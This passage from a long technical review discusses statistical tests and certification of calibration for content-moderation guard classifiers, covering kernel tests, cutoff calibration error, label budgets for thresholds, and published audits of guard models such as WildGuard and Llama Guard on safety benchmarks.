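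Chattejee and colleagues also tested networks trained to tell apart two kinds of photograph, using 100 draws of 1,000 test images each. Their test rejected calibration for the original networks in every draw. After isotonic regression, it rejected calibration in 5% to 8% of the draws for birds and cats, about what calibrated scores would produce, but in 13% to 17% for cats and dogs. The ECE for birds and cats, computed with 100 bins, fell only from 0.31 to 0.12. With about ten images per bin, much of the remaining 0.12 may be chance variation.

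### Which of two classifiers is better calibrated?

Lane points out that tests for comparing two models are much less common than tests of a single model, because their null distribution is hard to approximate. For a team choosing between two guards, *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes a measure that ranks classifiers but gives no p-value.

They object that SKCE depends on how often a classifier makes each prediction, as well as on how wrong the predictions are. They instead use conditional mean operators, which map each prediction to the average outcome that goes with it. One operator comes from the real labels and another from the predicted probabilities, and the measure is the squared distance between the two. In practice, this means fitting a smooth function that predicts the residuals from the predictions, then taking its squared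 norm.

Their first simulation used the same Dirichlet settings as the 2019 experiment. They compared two calibrated classifiers, one of which always gave each class 0.1, with overconfident and underconfident ones, and counted how often each measure preferred the calibrated classifier in 100 trials. ECE, SKCE and the new measure all succeeded with large samples, and the new measure was generally the most reliable with small ones. On real photographs, it put four classifiers in the right order in 700 of 1,000 samples of 500 images, while SKCE got the order wrong nearly half of the time. (The "right" order was the one that all three measures gave on the full 10,000 images.)

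In another simulation, the classifier was accurate in the middle of the input range and overconfident at the ends, where it gave 0.99 for a true probability of 0.73. When Moskvichev and Sejdinovic moved the inputs along the range, ECE and SKCE changed but the new measure stayed almost constant. They count this as an advantage, and it is one if the aim is to judge the classifier apart from any particular traffic. But if an operator's traffic moves towards the badly scored items, the operator will make more mistakes, and a measure that stays constant won't show the increase.

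SKCE values also tend to shrink as the number of classes grows. In their results, SKCE was about 0.0006 for a network with 10 classes and 0.00002 for one with 1,000, so raw SKCE values can't be compared between guards with different numbers of categories.

### Sets of predictors and continuous forecasts

Sometimes a system produces several predictions for the same item, as when Weng and colleagues asked the same safety question in 15 wordings. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some weighted mixture of the predictions is calibrated. An earlier test used the same weights for every item and tried weights at random, which made it reject too rarely. The new test trains a small neural network on separate data to choose weights for each item. It then tests the mixture by drawing new labels from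 the mixture's probabilities.

Jürgens and colleagues simulated 10 predictors, 10 classes and 400 test items, with 100 runs. In the miscalibrated cases, the true probabilities lay outside the set of possible mixtures, at 1%, 10% or 20% of the way from its edge to certainty about one class. The new test's false rejection rate stayed close to the nominal rate, and it missed miscalibration less often than its predecessor with three of the four calibration measures. The fourth, the kernel measure, was unreliable and had little power. This need not contradict the 2019 results, because Jürgens and colleagues used the linear estimator, which was already the weaker one there.

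The choice of measure also mattered on real photographs in 100 classes. For one set of ten networks, the test gave a p-value of 1.000 with a measure based on the log loss and 0.000 with one based on squared differences.

Two guards can pass this test together even if neither is calibrated. Suppose 10% of items are harmful, one guard scores every item 0, and another scores every item 1. A mixture with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives every item 0.10, exactly like Classifier B, so the pair passes. Jürgens and colleagues include a similar example. An operator who acts on one guard's score still has to test that guard.

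*Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* presents a test for forecasts of continuous quantities, so the test does not apply to harm classifiers. The "score" in the title is the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density, and yes-or-no labels have no density. The simulations used 100 data sets per setting, all with bell-shaped forecasts. The test wrongly rejected calibrated forecasts about 5% of the time, and in one miscalibrated setting it almost always rejected calibration with 256 or more observations.

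In those simulations, the 2022 kernel test rejected calibrated forecasts too often when it used badly tuned random draws to approximate its averages. A moderation team that tests combinations of harms with simulated label sets runs a similar risk if the sets overlap in the wrong way.

### How closely the simulations resemble moderation

In most moderation data, nearly everything is safe and some harms occur in perhaps 1 item in 1,000. The calibrated generator of 2019 gives every class a base rate of 10%. In the overwritten generator, class 1 has 55% of the labels but an average predicted probability of only 10%. A real guard would at least have learned that most items are safe. In Chattejee and colleagues' simulation, the lowest base rate is about 10% in the calibrated version and 4.5% in the miscalibrated one.

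The difference matters because tests can be unreliable when cases are rare. Suppose a guard gives all 1,000 items a self-harm score of 0.001, and this is the true probability for each item. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no self-harm. In that case, every residual is −0.001 and every pair contributes the same tiny positive amount, so the estimated variation is zero, and the normal approximation and the bootstrap both give a p-value of 0. Tested alone, this calibrated category would therefore fail in about 37% of samples instead of 5%. The problem is smaller when scores vary widely, but none of the kernel simulations would have revealed it.

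Older tests have similar trouble. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) compares tests for a single yes-or-no outcome, including on sparse data, where many groups of items have very few expected cases. In the sparsest settings, several well-known tests, including the Pearson and deviance tests, rejected correct models at rates approaching 100%. The Stute–Zhu and Copas tests kept that rate close to 5% in all settings. Some tests rarely rejected correct models but also missed real errors.

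Drawing new labels from the scores would correct the self-harm example if the analyst keeps the scores fixed. About 45% of the redrawn samples have an SKCE estimate at least as large as that of a sample with no cases, so the p-value is about 0.45 and the category passes. Chattejee and colleagues prove that such a resampling test controls false rejections at any sample size. When a category is tested alone, using only its own scores, the test needs no assumption about how harms overlap.

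None of these studies simulates overlapping labels or models reviewer error. Yet the overwritten generator could also describe a perfectly calibrated classifier whose reviewers mark half of all items as class 1 without looking. The data would be the same in both cases, so the test cannot distinguish a miscalibrated classifier from bad labels. Even a low rate of reviewer error matters for rare harms. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless items as self-harm, items with a correct score of 0.001 will be labeled self-harm at a rate of about 0.011.

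A moderation team can easily run a more realistic simulation. It treats the guard's scores on a sample of real traffic as the true probabilities, then draws labels from them and runs the planned test, repeating these last two steps perhaps 1,000 times. The share of rejections is the false rejection rate for that guard's mix of scores. To measure power, the team makes the true probability of one category, say, ten times its score and measures the share of rejections again. Using one random number per item for all categories makes the harms overlap as much as possible, while using separate numbers makes them independent given the scores. The team can also flip a small share of the labels to see how much reviewer error would make the test start rejecting calibrated scores.

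## What theory says a calibration test can guarantee about a threshold

After testing a guard, a team might report that the test did not reject calibration, that the calibration error is below some limit with 95% confidence, or that decisions at the guard's threshold are sound. These are separate claims, and passing a test of the kind described so far supports only the first.

### Why passing a test proves little

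Suppose 200 items each have a self-harm score of 0.04. If the scores are calibrated, about 8 of the items should be harmful, and reviewers find 10. The one-sided p-value is about 0.28, so the test does not reject calibration. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. A threshold of 0.05 allows all 200 items, which is right if the true rate is 3% but not if it is 8%, and the data are compatible with both rates.

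With only 20 items, the test would miss even a true rate of 10% about two times in three, so a vendor who wanted a guard to pass could label fewer items.

*T-Cal* proves that no test can reliably detect miscalibration, even with a large sample, if the true frequency of harm can be any continuous function of the score. Such a function could zigzag around the line of perfect calibration too finely for the sample to reveal it. If the frequency changes smoothly with the score, a test can detect miscalibration, but only above a minimum size that shrinks as the sample grows.

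### Reversing the null hypothesis

To support the claim that the error at a single score is small, a team can use the null hypothesis that the true rate differs from the score by more than some tolerance ε. The team rejects this hypothesis only if the whole confidence interval lies within ε of the score. With a tolerance of 0.01, the interval in the example would have to fit between 3% and 5%, and it doesn't. Under this test, a small sample makes it harder for the guard to pass.

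Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, draw a band that contains the whole curve of true rates with 95% confidence, assuming only that the rate never falls as the score rises. In any run of items with neighbouring scores, the lowest-scoring item has the lowest true rate, so the number of harmful items in the run gives an upper limit on the rate at that item's score and at every lower score. The run likewise gives a lower limit on the rate at its highest-scoring item's score and at every higher score. The method computes these limits for every possible run and keeps the tightest at each score.

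With so many limits, each can have only a tiny chance of being wrong. For N distinct scores, that chance is 0.05/(N² + N), or about 1 in 20 million when N is 1,000. This makes the bands wide, and Dimitriadis and colleagues say the bands need at least 5,000 observations to be useful.

Their example tests three models that predict low birth weight, using 1 million US birth records from 2017 that were set aside for testing. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older test that compares predictions with frequencies in bins, rejected all three models with p-values of essentially zero. But the band showed that one of them was very good. Where that model predicted a 5% chance, the band put the true rate between 4.6% and 6.7%. The band also showed at which predictions the other two models were faulty. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the bands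 and the reversed test beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) compute an upper limit on the expected calibration error (ECE) in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*. If the true rate never falls as the score rises, they can fit a step function to part of the labels, measure the average gap between the scores and that function on the rest, and add margins for the uncertainty in both steps. Operators who don't want to make this assumption can instead add a little random noise to each score, which blends neighbouring scores and forces the true rate to change gradually with the score.

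The noise hardly affected AUROC in three classification tasks, and it gave the tightest limits on four real data sets, including Civil Comments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. But certifying an ECE to within about 0.01 takes roughly 10 million labelled items, and the theory implies that halving the margin takes about eight times as many. The noise also seems a poor fit for rare harms, because at the level Ciosek and colleagues recommend for their tasks, it would raise a score of 0.001 to about 0.02 on average.

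Reversing the distribution-free bound for the kernel test also gives an upper limit on the true squared kernel calibration error (SKCE). With 1,000 items and two categories, that limit is 0.22 above the unbiased estimate, with 95% confidence. The true SKCE in the earlier example with categories A and B was 0.0041, so a limit 0.22 above the estimate rules out almost nothing.

### Testable and actionable measures

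Even a certified small calibration error helps an operator only if the error is measured in a way that bears on the operator's decisions. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) want a calibration measure to be testable, meaning that a finite sample is enough to estimate it, and actionable, meaning that a small value guarantees good decisions.

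The analysis uses the familiar loss rule, scaled so that a false alarm has a loss of τ and a miss has a loss of 1 − τ, which makes τ the right threshold for accurate scores. It then measures how much an operator who blocks at τ could reduce this loss by first replacing each score with some other value.

ECE is actionable, because remapping the scores can't reduce the loss in a decision task by more than the true ECE, though the reduction can be much smaller. Gopalan and Hu describe scores that are all too high by the same small amount ε. The ECE is ε, but remapping the scores reduces the loss in any decision task by at most about ε², because so few decisions change.

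However, ECE is not testable in general. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a procedure guarantees a low ECE from n items, whatever the data, the classifier it returns must usually give most items one of at most about n² distinct scores. A team can meet this condition by rounding scores to two decimals, which leaves only 101 possible scores to check one by one, as long as it also uses the rounded scores for its decisions.

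### The distance from calibration

The distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the average change needed to turn the scores into perfectly calibrated ones:

dCE = min over calibrated g of E|g(X) − s(X)|

Here s(X) is the score of item X, and g(X) is its score from some perfectly calibrated classifier. Unlike ECE, this measure changes only slightly when the scores change slightly. This is also its weakness, because a tiny change in scores can flip every decision made at a threshold.

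Classifier B gives all 1,000 items a score of 0.10, and 100 of them are harmful. If its scores shift slightly in the wrong direction, to 0.099 for the harmful items and 0.101 for the harmless ones, the distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But with a threshold of 0.10, the operator now blocks all 900 harmless items and passes all 100 harmful ones. At this threshold a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so the loss is equivalent to 900 + 9 × 100 = 1,800 false alarms. Blocking everything or blocking nothing would each give a loss of 900. Rossellini and colleagues use a similar example to show that the distance from calibration is not actionable.

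The kernel measure also changes little when the scores do, so a small value of it says just as little about the loss.

Rossellini and colleagues count the distance as testable, but later results qualify this. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Estimating it to within ε, above or below, requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as √M/ε, where M is the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for text.

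Qiao also shows that about 1/ε³ samples are enough to ensure that the distance in the sample is rarely more than ε above the true distance. A team could use this result to show that a guard is at least a certain distance from calibration, but not to certify that it is close.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, consider what an analyst can learn about a classifier's distance from perfect calibration using only scores and labels. The smooth calibration error is easy to estimate and is within a factor of 2 of the smallest distance compatible with the scores and labels, but the true distance can be far larger. By their constants, an error of 0.01 guarantees only that the true distance is below 0.57. They also show that estimating the largest compatible distance any more precisely takes a sample that grows with the number of distinct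 scores.

The same paper extends an earlier remedy for the bad decisions, which is to add random noise to the scores before applying the threshold. In the example, noise of up to 0.03 in either direction would reduce the loss from 1,800 to about 930, close to the original Classifier B's loss of 900. But two identical posts could then get different decisions, which a moderation team might find hard to defend.

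### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure that has both properties. The cutoff calibration error is the largest total error over any range of scores:

Δ = max over intervals I of |E[(Y − s) × 1(s in I)]|

The term 1(s in I) is 1 if the score lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. On a sample, the measure is the Kuiper statistic that Guy and colleagues used for groups, applied to all the items together. It is 0.091 for the altered Classifier B, so it detects the problem that the distance from calibration misses.

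The cutoff error is actionable in a limited sense. The loss from blocking at τ is at most 2Δ above the lowest loss from any monotone rewriting of the scores, meaning one that never reverses the order of two scores. Applying τ after a monotone rewriting has the same effect as picking a different threshold on the original scores, so a small cutoff error means that tuning the threshold would not help much. A poor classifier can also have a small cutoff error, as the original Classifier B does with an error of 0.

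The restriction to monotone rewritings seems reasonable. Rossellini and colleagues point out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. In 100 simulated data sets, avoidable losses tended to be small when cutoff errors were small, while the distance from calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with those losses.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It defines a tester that, with probability at least 2/3, rejects a classifier if rewriting its scores could reduce its expected loss by more than α, and accepts it if the possible reduction is at most β. If the reduction falls between β and α, the tester may do either. No tester works with a finite sample if all rewritings are allowed, or even if only gradual ones are.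 Testers exist for monotone rewritings, and the sample they need grows roughly with 1/(α − β)².

The cutoff error is also testable. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate from n items is off by no more than

(20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n

For 95% confidence, the margin is about 22.4/√n. With 10,000 items it is 0.22, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 5 million items. Rossellini and colleagues turn the bound into a procedure that trains a classifier on half of the data and checks it on the other half. If the classifier fails the check, the procedure returns a constant score equal to the base rate, as Classifier B does.

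For rare harms, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the threshold is 0.05. Passing every item without the classifier would give a loss of 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.00095 per item. The guarantee is useful only if 2Δ is below that, so Δ has to be under 0.0005. By the formula, certifying a Δ that small would take more than 2 billion items.

The formula is very conservative because it must hold for every possible distribution. With 10,000 items from a calibrated category with this base rate, chance alone would produce an estimate of at most about 0.0005 on average. A margin from simulation would therefore require far fewer than 2 billion items, though still well over 10,000.

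### Guarantees for many categories at once

A guarantee for the whole set of scores is much harder to get. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) note in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error* that, under one natural definition of the distance, the number of samples needed to test whether a classifier is perfectly calibrated grows exponentially with the number of classes.

They avoid this by combining the errors differently. They sort whole predictions into bins, and for each bin and class they multiply the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency by the bin's share of all items. If only the largest product must be below ε, their algorithm can recalibrate a classifier with about 1/ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 10,000 for an ε of 0.01. If the square root of the sum of the squared products must be below ε, it needs about 4/ε⁴ samples, or 400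 million for the same ε.

The less demanding version needs less because it automatically passes any bin with less than a share ε of the items. This is a serious drawback for moderation. Both classifiers in the earlier rare-harm example have a largest product of 0.009, so both would pass at ε = 0.01.

Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026) study a different remedy in *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*, calibrating only the quantity that the decision depends on. Approximate guarantees are difficult for discrete decisions such as "block" or "pass", because the decision doesn't show how close the probabilities were to producing a different one. They therefore convert the probabilities to a continuous number and base the decision on that number. One number is enough if the decisions form an ordered scale whose boundaries don't meet,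 as "pass", "review" and "block" might. In moderation, the simplest case is probably the separate score for "any harm" suggested earlier.

### How many labels a threshold needs

An operator with one threshold per category can ask for much less than calibration at every score. To estimate the true rate near a score of 0.05 to within ±0.01, with 95% confidence, a team needs

n = 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.96 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,825

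labelled items with about that score. For 13 categories sampled separately, the total is about 23,700. Running the guard is much cheaper than labelling, so the team can score a lot of traffic and send reviewers only the items near the threshold. If 1% of traffic scores between 0.04 and 0.06, it takes about 180,000 scored items to find 1,825 of them.

Certifying that the rate lies between 0.04 and 0.06 takes more labels than estimating the rate, because the whole confidence interval has to fit inside that range. With 1,825 items, it fits only if the observed rate is almost exactly 0.05.

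| Goal | Items per category | Items for 13 categories |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% interval of ±0.01 for each category | 1,825 | 23,700 |
| Intervals of ±0.01 that are all correct at once, with 95% confidence | 3,970 | 51,600 |
| An 80% chance of certifying each category | 4,100 | 53,000 |
| An 80% chance of certifying all 13 | 7,700 | 100,000 |

The last two rows assume that the scores are perfectly calibrated, the samples are independent, and the team tests each side of the range at the 0.05 level.

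Random sampling is impractical for rare harms. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 random items contain about 10 harmful ones. If the threshold catches 8 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from 44% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to about ±5 percentage points takes about 250 harmful items, which requires a random sample of about 250,000.

Labelling items near the threshold does not reveal harmful items that get very low scores. If reviewers find nothing harmful among n low-scoring items, the 95% upper limit on the share of such items that are harmful is about 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are harmful, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 and find none harmful.

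Testing many categories also produces false alarms. If all 13 are calibrated and the team runs 13 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^13, or 49%. The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05/13, or 0.0038, which keeps this chance at 5% or less even if the tests are not independent.

But the correction also makes it easier for a miscalibrated category to pass. A category with a p-value of 0.011 fails when tested alone but passes when tested as one of 13.

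With the reversed null hypothesis, a team that certifies the guard only if all 13 categories pass needs no correction for multiple tests. The team would wrongly certify the guard only if every bad category passed, and each has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the team instead publishes a list of the categories that passed, it needs the correction, because each bad category has its own chance of getting onto the list.

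### Is a good ranking enough?

An operator could reasonably skip all of this. Suppose the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. It can collect 10,000 harmless items, sort them by score, and set the threshold at the 100th highest score. On similar traffic, the false-positive rate will average 1%, and about 95% of such samples will give a rate between 0.8% and 1.2%.

This method works for any classifier with continuous scores, calibrated or not. It needs no harmful items, which are hard to find. The same 10,000 items can set the thresholds for all 13 categories, which is fewer than half the labels needed to estimate the true rates near 13 thresholds. Each category gets the lowest threshold that fits the budget, so no other threshold within the budget catches more harm.

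A threshold set to meet a false-positive limit can still meet it after a change that breaks calibration. Suppose the limit is 1% and the share of harmful items doubles, but harmful and harmless items each look the same as before. The false-positive rate stays at 1%, but the scores that used to be calibrated are now too low.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* proves that isotonic regression, given enough data, finds a single monotone transformation of a classifier's scores that does nearly as well, for every bounded cost function, as the best monotone transformation for that function. An operator whose classifier already ranks well can therefore turn its scores into usable probabilities later.

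Meeting a 1% false-alarm budget doesn't show that 1% is the right number. Suppose the hate and self-harm thresholds both meet it, but 30% of the items just above the hate threshold are harmful, compared with only 2% of those just above the self-harm threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm in both categories, each threshold should be set where 5% of items are harmful. The hate threshold is then too high and the self-harm threshold is too low, and shifting some of the budget to hate would catch more harm with the same number of false alarms. If a missed self-harm item is instead 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the self-harm threshold should be set where 1% of items are harmful, so both thresholds are too high.

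Rankings within each harm category don't put the categories on a common scale, so an operator can't use them to compare thresholds across categories. The operator has to estimate the rate of harm near each threshold, which amounts to checking calibration at that point.

Weng and colleagues' results suggest that the team also has to reset all 13 thresholds when harmless traffic changes. Calibrated scores may also need new labels after such a change, so this point is weaker than the one about costs.

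## Audits of guard models on public benchmarks

Published audits of guard models reduce each guard's output to a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", run the guard on public benchmarks, and report an expected calibration error (ECE) for its confidence. This is a coarser measurement than an operator needs, because the operator needs accurate scores near each threshold.

### Nine guards on 12 benchmarks

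Liu and colleagues ran the first broad audit, published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. They tested nine guards, all of which can judge responses and six of which can also judge prompts. Average ECE on prompts ranged from a best of 0.144, for the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, to a worst of 0.285, for the original Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from a best of 0.114, for MD-Judge, to a worst of 0.280, for a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark.

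Each guard's ECE varied a lot between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 0.050 on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, and 0.338 on OpenAI Moderation, a set of 1,680 prompts. Most of the guards were overconfident. On one test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%.

Confidence here is the probability of the verdict the guard chose, so it is never below 0.5. An unsafe score of 0.03 counts as 0.97 confidence in "safe" and goes into the same bin as an unsafe score of 0.97. With the audit's 15 bins, the top bin holds every unsafe score below 0.067 or above 0.933, so the audit can't show whether scores near a threshold of 0.05 are right. It measures top-label calibration, which looked perfect in an earlier example even though both of the guard's unsafe scores were 0.1 too high.

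Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on about 600 jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get past a model's safety training. ECE ranged from 0.349 to 0.693 when the six guards judged these prompts, and from 0.121 to 0.308 when all nine judged the responses. WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the prompts and an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8%. Liu and colleagues take this as a warning that a guard can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities.

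Overconfidence can't be the main cause of WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.349 if its F1 of 92.8% was computed on the same labels. That F1 means that at least 86.6% of its verdicts were right. Overconfident bins can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, which is at most 0.134. The remaining 0.215 or more must come from bins where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied.

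The results also varied with the AI model that wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 0.092 on answers from Qwen and 0.373 on answers from Koala. But each model's subset has only 33 to 69 responses, and binned ECE is badly inflated on samples that small, so the differences may be partly noise.

Guards let the prompt influence their verdict on the response, which is a likely source of error. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3's average probability for "safe" was 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a similar test with 250 real, safe responses, each paired once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. WildGuard's probability that the response was unsafe averaged 0.29 higher with the unsafe prompt. The calibration of such a guard will depend on how often the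 chatbot refuses harmful requests, because a refusal is a safe response to an unsafe prompt.

### Benchmarks with only harmful prompts

Two of the seven prompt benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts) and HarmBench (239), contain no harmless prompts. Every error on them is therefore a missed harmful prompt, and the ECE of a guard that is highly confident in all its verdicts is close to its miss rate. For example, if a guard gives every verdict with a confidence of 0.98 and misses 30% of the prompts, its accuracy is 0.70 and its ECE is 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28.

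A guard that is perfectly calibrated on ordinary traffic can have a high ECE on a benchmark that contains only harmful items. Suppose that in ordinary traffic it gives 100 items a score of 0.9 and 900 items a score of 0.1, and 90 items in each group are harmful. On a set of only those 180 harmful items, it classifies half correctly, but its confidence in the predicted label is 0.9 for every item, so its ECE is 0.4.

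These two sets decide much of the audit's ranking. The published results for each benchmark allow a second average over the five sets that contain both kinds of prompt:

| Guard | Average ECE, all seven sets | Average ECE, five mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.181 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.192 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.197 |
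| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.207 |
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.197 |

On the mixed sets, Aegis-Guard-Permissive, one of two guards from Nvidia, replaces WildGuard in first place, and the gap between the best and worst guards shrinks from 0.141 to 0.052. Llama Guard ranked last mostly because of HarmBench, where its ECE was 0.681, probably because it missed most of the prompts.

### Three cheap repairs

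Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that need no retraining. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest and used it throughout, since moderation teams often have no labelled data that match their traffic. This helped little on prompts, lowering a guard's average ECE by at most 0.022. On responses, it lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards by up to 0.033, but raised it from 0.114 to 0.145 for MD-Judge, one of the few guards that had not been overconfident.

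Contextual calibration needs no labels. It feeds the guard an empty input, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the verdicts' probabilities as bias. It then divides each verdict's probability by its probability on the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005, or 199, which raises an "unsafe" probability of 0.01 to 0.67.

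For WildGuard, this cut ECE from 0.063 to 0.001 on HarmBench and from 0.044 to 0.002 on SimpleSafetyTests. On OpenAI Moderation, where 69% of the prompts are harmless, ECE rose from 0.338 to 0.587. A program that flagged every prompt with certainty would show the same pattern, with an ECE of 0 on the first two sets and 0.69 on the third.

Contextual calibration improved the average across the seven prompt sets for five of the six guards, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts. But on the five sets that mix safe and harmful prompts, it helped only two guards, Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive. Much of its apparent benefit therefore comes from raising scores on the other two sets, where a higher score is always right. On responses, it made calibration worse for seven of the nine guards.

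The third method, batch calibration, divides each prediction by the average over a batch of unlabelled items. This moves an item with an average score to 0.5, which is reasonable if about half of the batch is harmful. It made the prompt average worse for all six guards. It could do far more damage in live traffic, where the average unsafe score might be 0.01 and every item with that score would move to 0.5.

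### Guards and general-purpose models on the same items

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark, from July 2026, avoids one-sided sets by taking 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven benchmarks. Six general-purpose language models choose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag), and their confidence is the probability they assign to the letter they choose. Four guard models use their own formats, and Hu leaves out one benchmark for them because it concerns everyday morality rather than content safety.

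| Model | ECE | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 19% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 10% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 85% | 8% |
| Aegis 7B (guard) | 0.076 | 19% | 17% |
| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 0.092 | 13% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 0.155 | 5% | 35% |
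| ShieldGemma 9B (guard) | 0.178 | 4% | 50% |

The guards' ECE averages 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The guards also raise fewer false alarms. But ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, misses half of the harmful items.

OLMo has nearly the lowest ECE of the general-purpose models, but it misses more than half of the harmful items. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. OLMo was right 68% of the time, so its ECE implies an average confidence of about 0.80. Gemma was right 83% of the time, but its ECE was worse because its average confidence was about 0.99.

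Pooling the seven benchmarks also makes OLMo look better calibrated than it is. Its ECE was 0.039 on Aegis but 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items. Its average ECE over the seven benchmarks is 0.172, about the same as Gemma's 0.171. Small samples inflate ECE on single benchmarks, but Gemma's average is only 0.003 above its pooled value, so most of the gap between OLMo's average and pooled ECE probably comes from errors that cancel when the benchmarks are pooled.

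Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B gets 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, which fits a model that flags nearly everything. These numbers clearly show the direction of its mistakes, but they are poor measures of calibration because even a calibrated classifier can get a high ECE on one group alone. The same problem applies to the sets with only harmful prompts.

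When Hu asked the six models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, each had a lower ECE than with its token probabilities. ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.040 for OLMo and from 0.368 to 0.189 for Llama. But stated confidence was less useful for identifying mistakes, so a team that sends doubtful items to reviewers should still use the token probabilities.

The option letters also affect the results. When Hu swapped them, OLMo's miss rate on the morality benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. A general-purpose model's ECE therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it, much as Weng and colleagues found with their 15 wordings.

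### When a temperature changes decisions

Hu fitted each model's temperature on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The 2.8- to 6.0-fold reduction mentioned earlier brought ECE to between 0.035 and 0.051 for five of the models, but Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118. Temperature scaling can weaken Llama's bias toward flagging but can't reverse it, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

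Temperature scaling leaves every decision unchanged only at a threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit (here, the log of the odds of "unsafe") of 0, and dividing a logit by a temperature never changes its sign.

Temperature scaling can change which items an operator blocks at any threshold other than 0.5, because those thresholds correspond to nonzero logits. A threshold of 0.05, for example, corresponds to a logit of −2.94. An item with a logit of −10 has a score of 0.00005 and passes. Dividing its logit by a temperature of 5 gives −2, which raises the score to 0.12, so the operator now blocks it. At a threshold of 0.95, the same temperature lowers the score of an item with a logit of 10 from 0.99995 to 0.88, so the operator no longer blocks it.

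Applying a threshold t after temperature scaling is equivalent to applying a threshold whose logit is T times that of t to the original scores. With t = 0.05 and T = 5, that logit is −14.7, which corresponds to an original score of 4 × 10⁻⁷. At the same t, Hu's temperatures give cutoffs of about 0.0004 for OLMo (T = 2.7) and 3 × 10⁻¹² for Llama (T = 9.0). An operator who wants to keep the old decisions therefore has to move the threshold, from 0.05 to 0.36 when T = 5.

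The new decisions are better if items with a scaled score of 0.12 are harmful about 12% of the time. Hu's ECE doesn't measure this, because it puts an unsafe score of 0.12 in the same bin as one of 0.88.

The benchmark's base rate is also a problem. Half of its items are harmful, so a temperature fitted on it suits traffic that is half harmful. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful, and harmful and harmless items otherwise look the same as in the benchmark, the odds of harm for every item are 99 times smaller. The true probability that the item with a score of 0.12 is harmful is then about 0.0014. The operator was right to pass it, but temperature scaling would have led the operator to block it.

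### Newer guards

LLaDA-Guard, the model in *Safety Reconstructed*, predicts the text from the label, the reverse of what most guards do. It masks some of the words and computes how probable they are if the text is unsafe, then does the same for "safe". The difference between the two log-probabilities is the logit of the unsafe score. That score is a probability of harm only if harmful and harmless items are equally common. If 1% of items are harmful, an operator would have to subtract about 4.6 from every logit before converting it to a probability.

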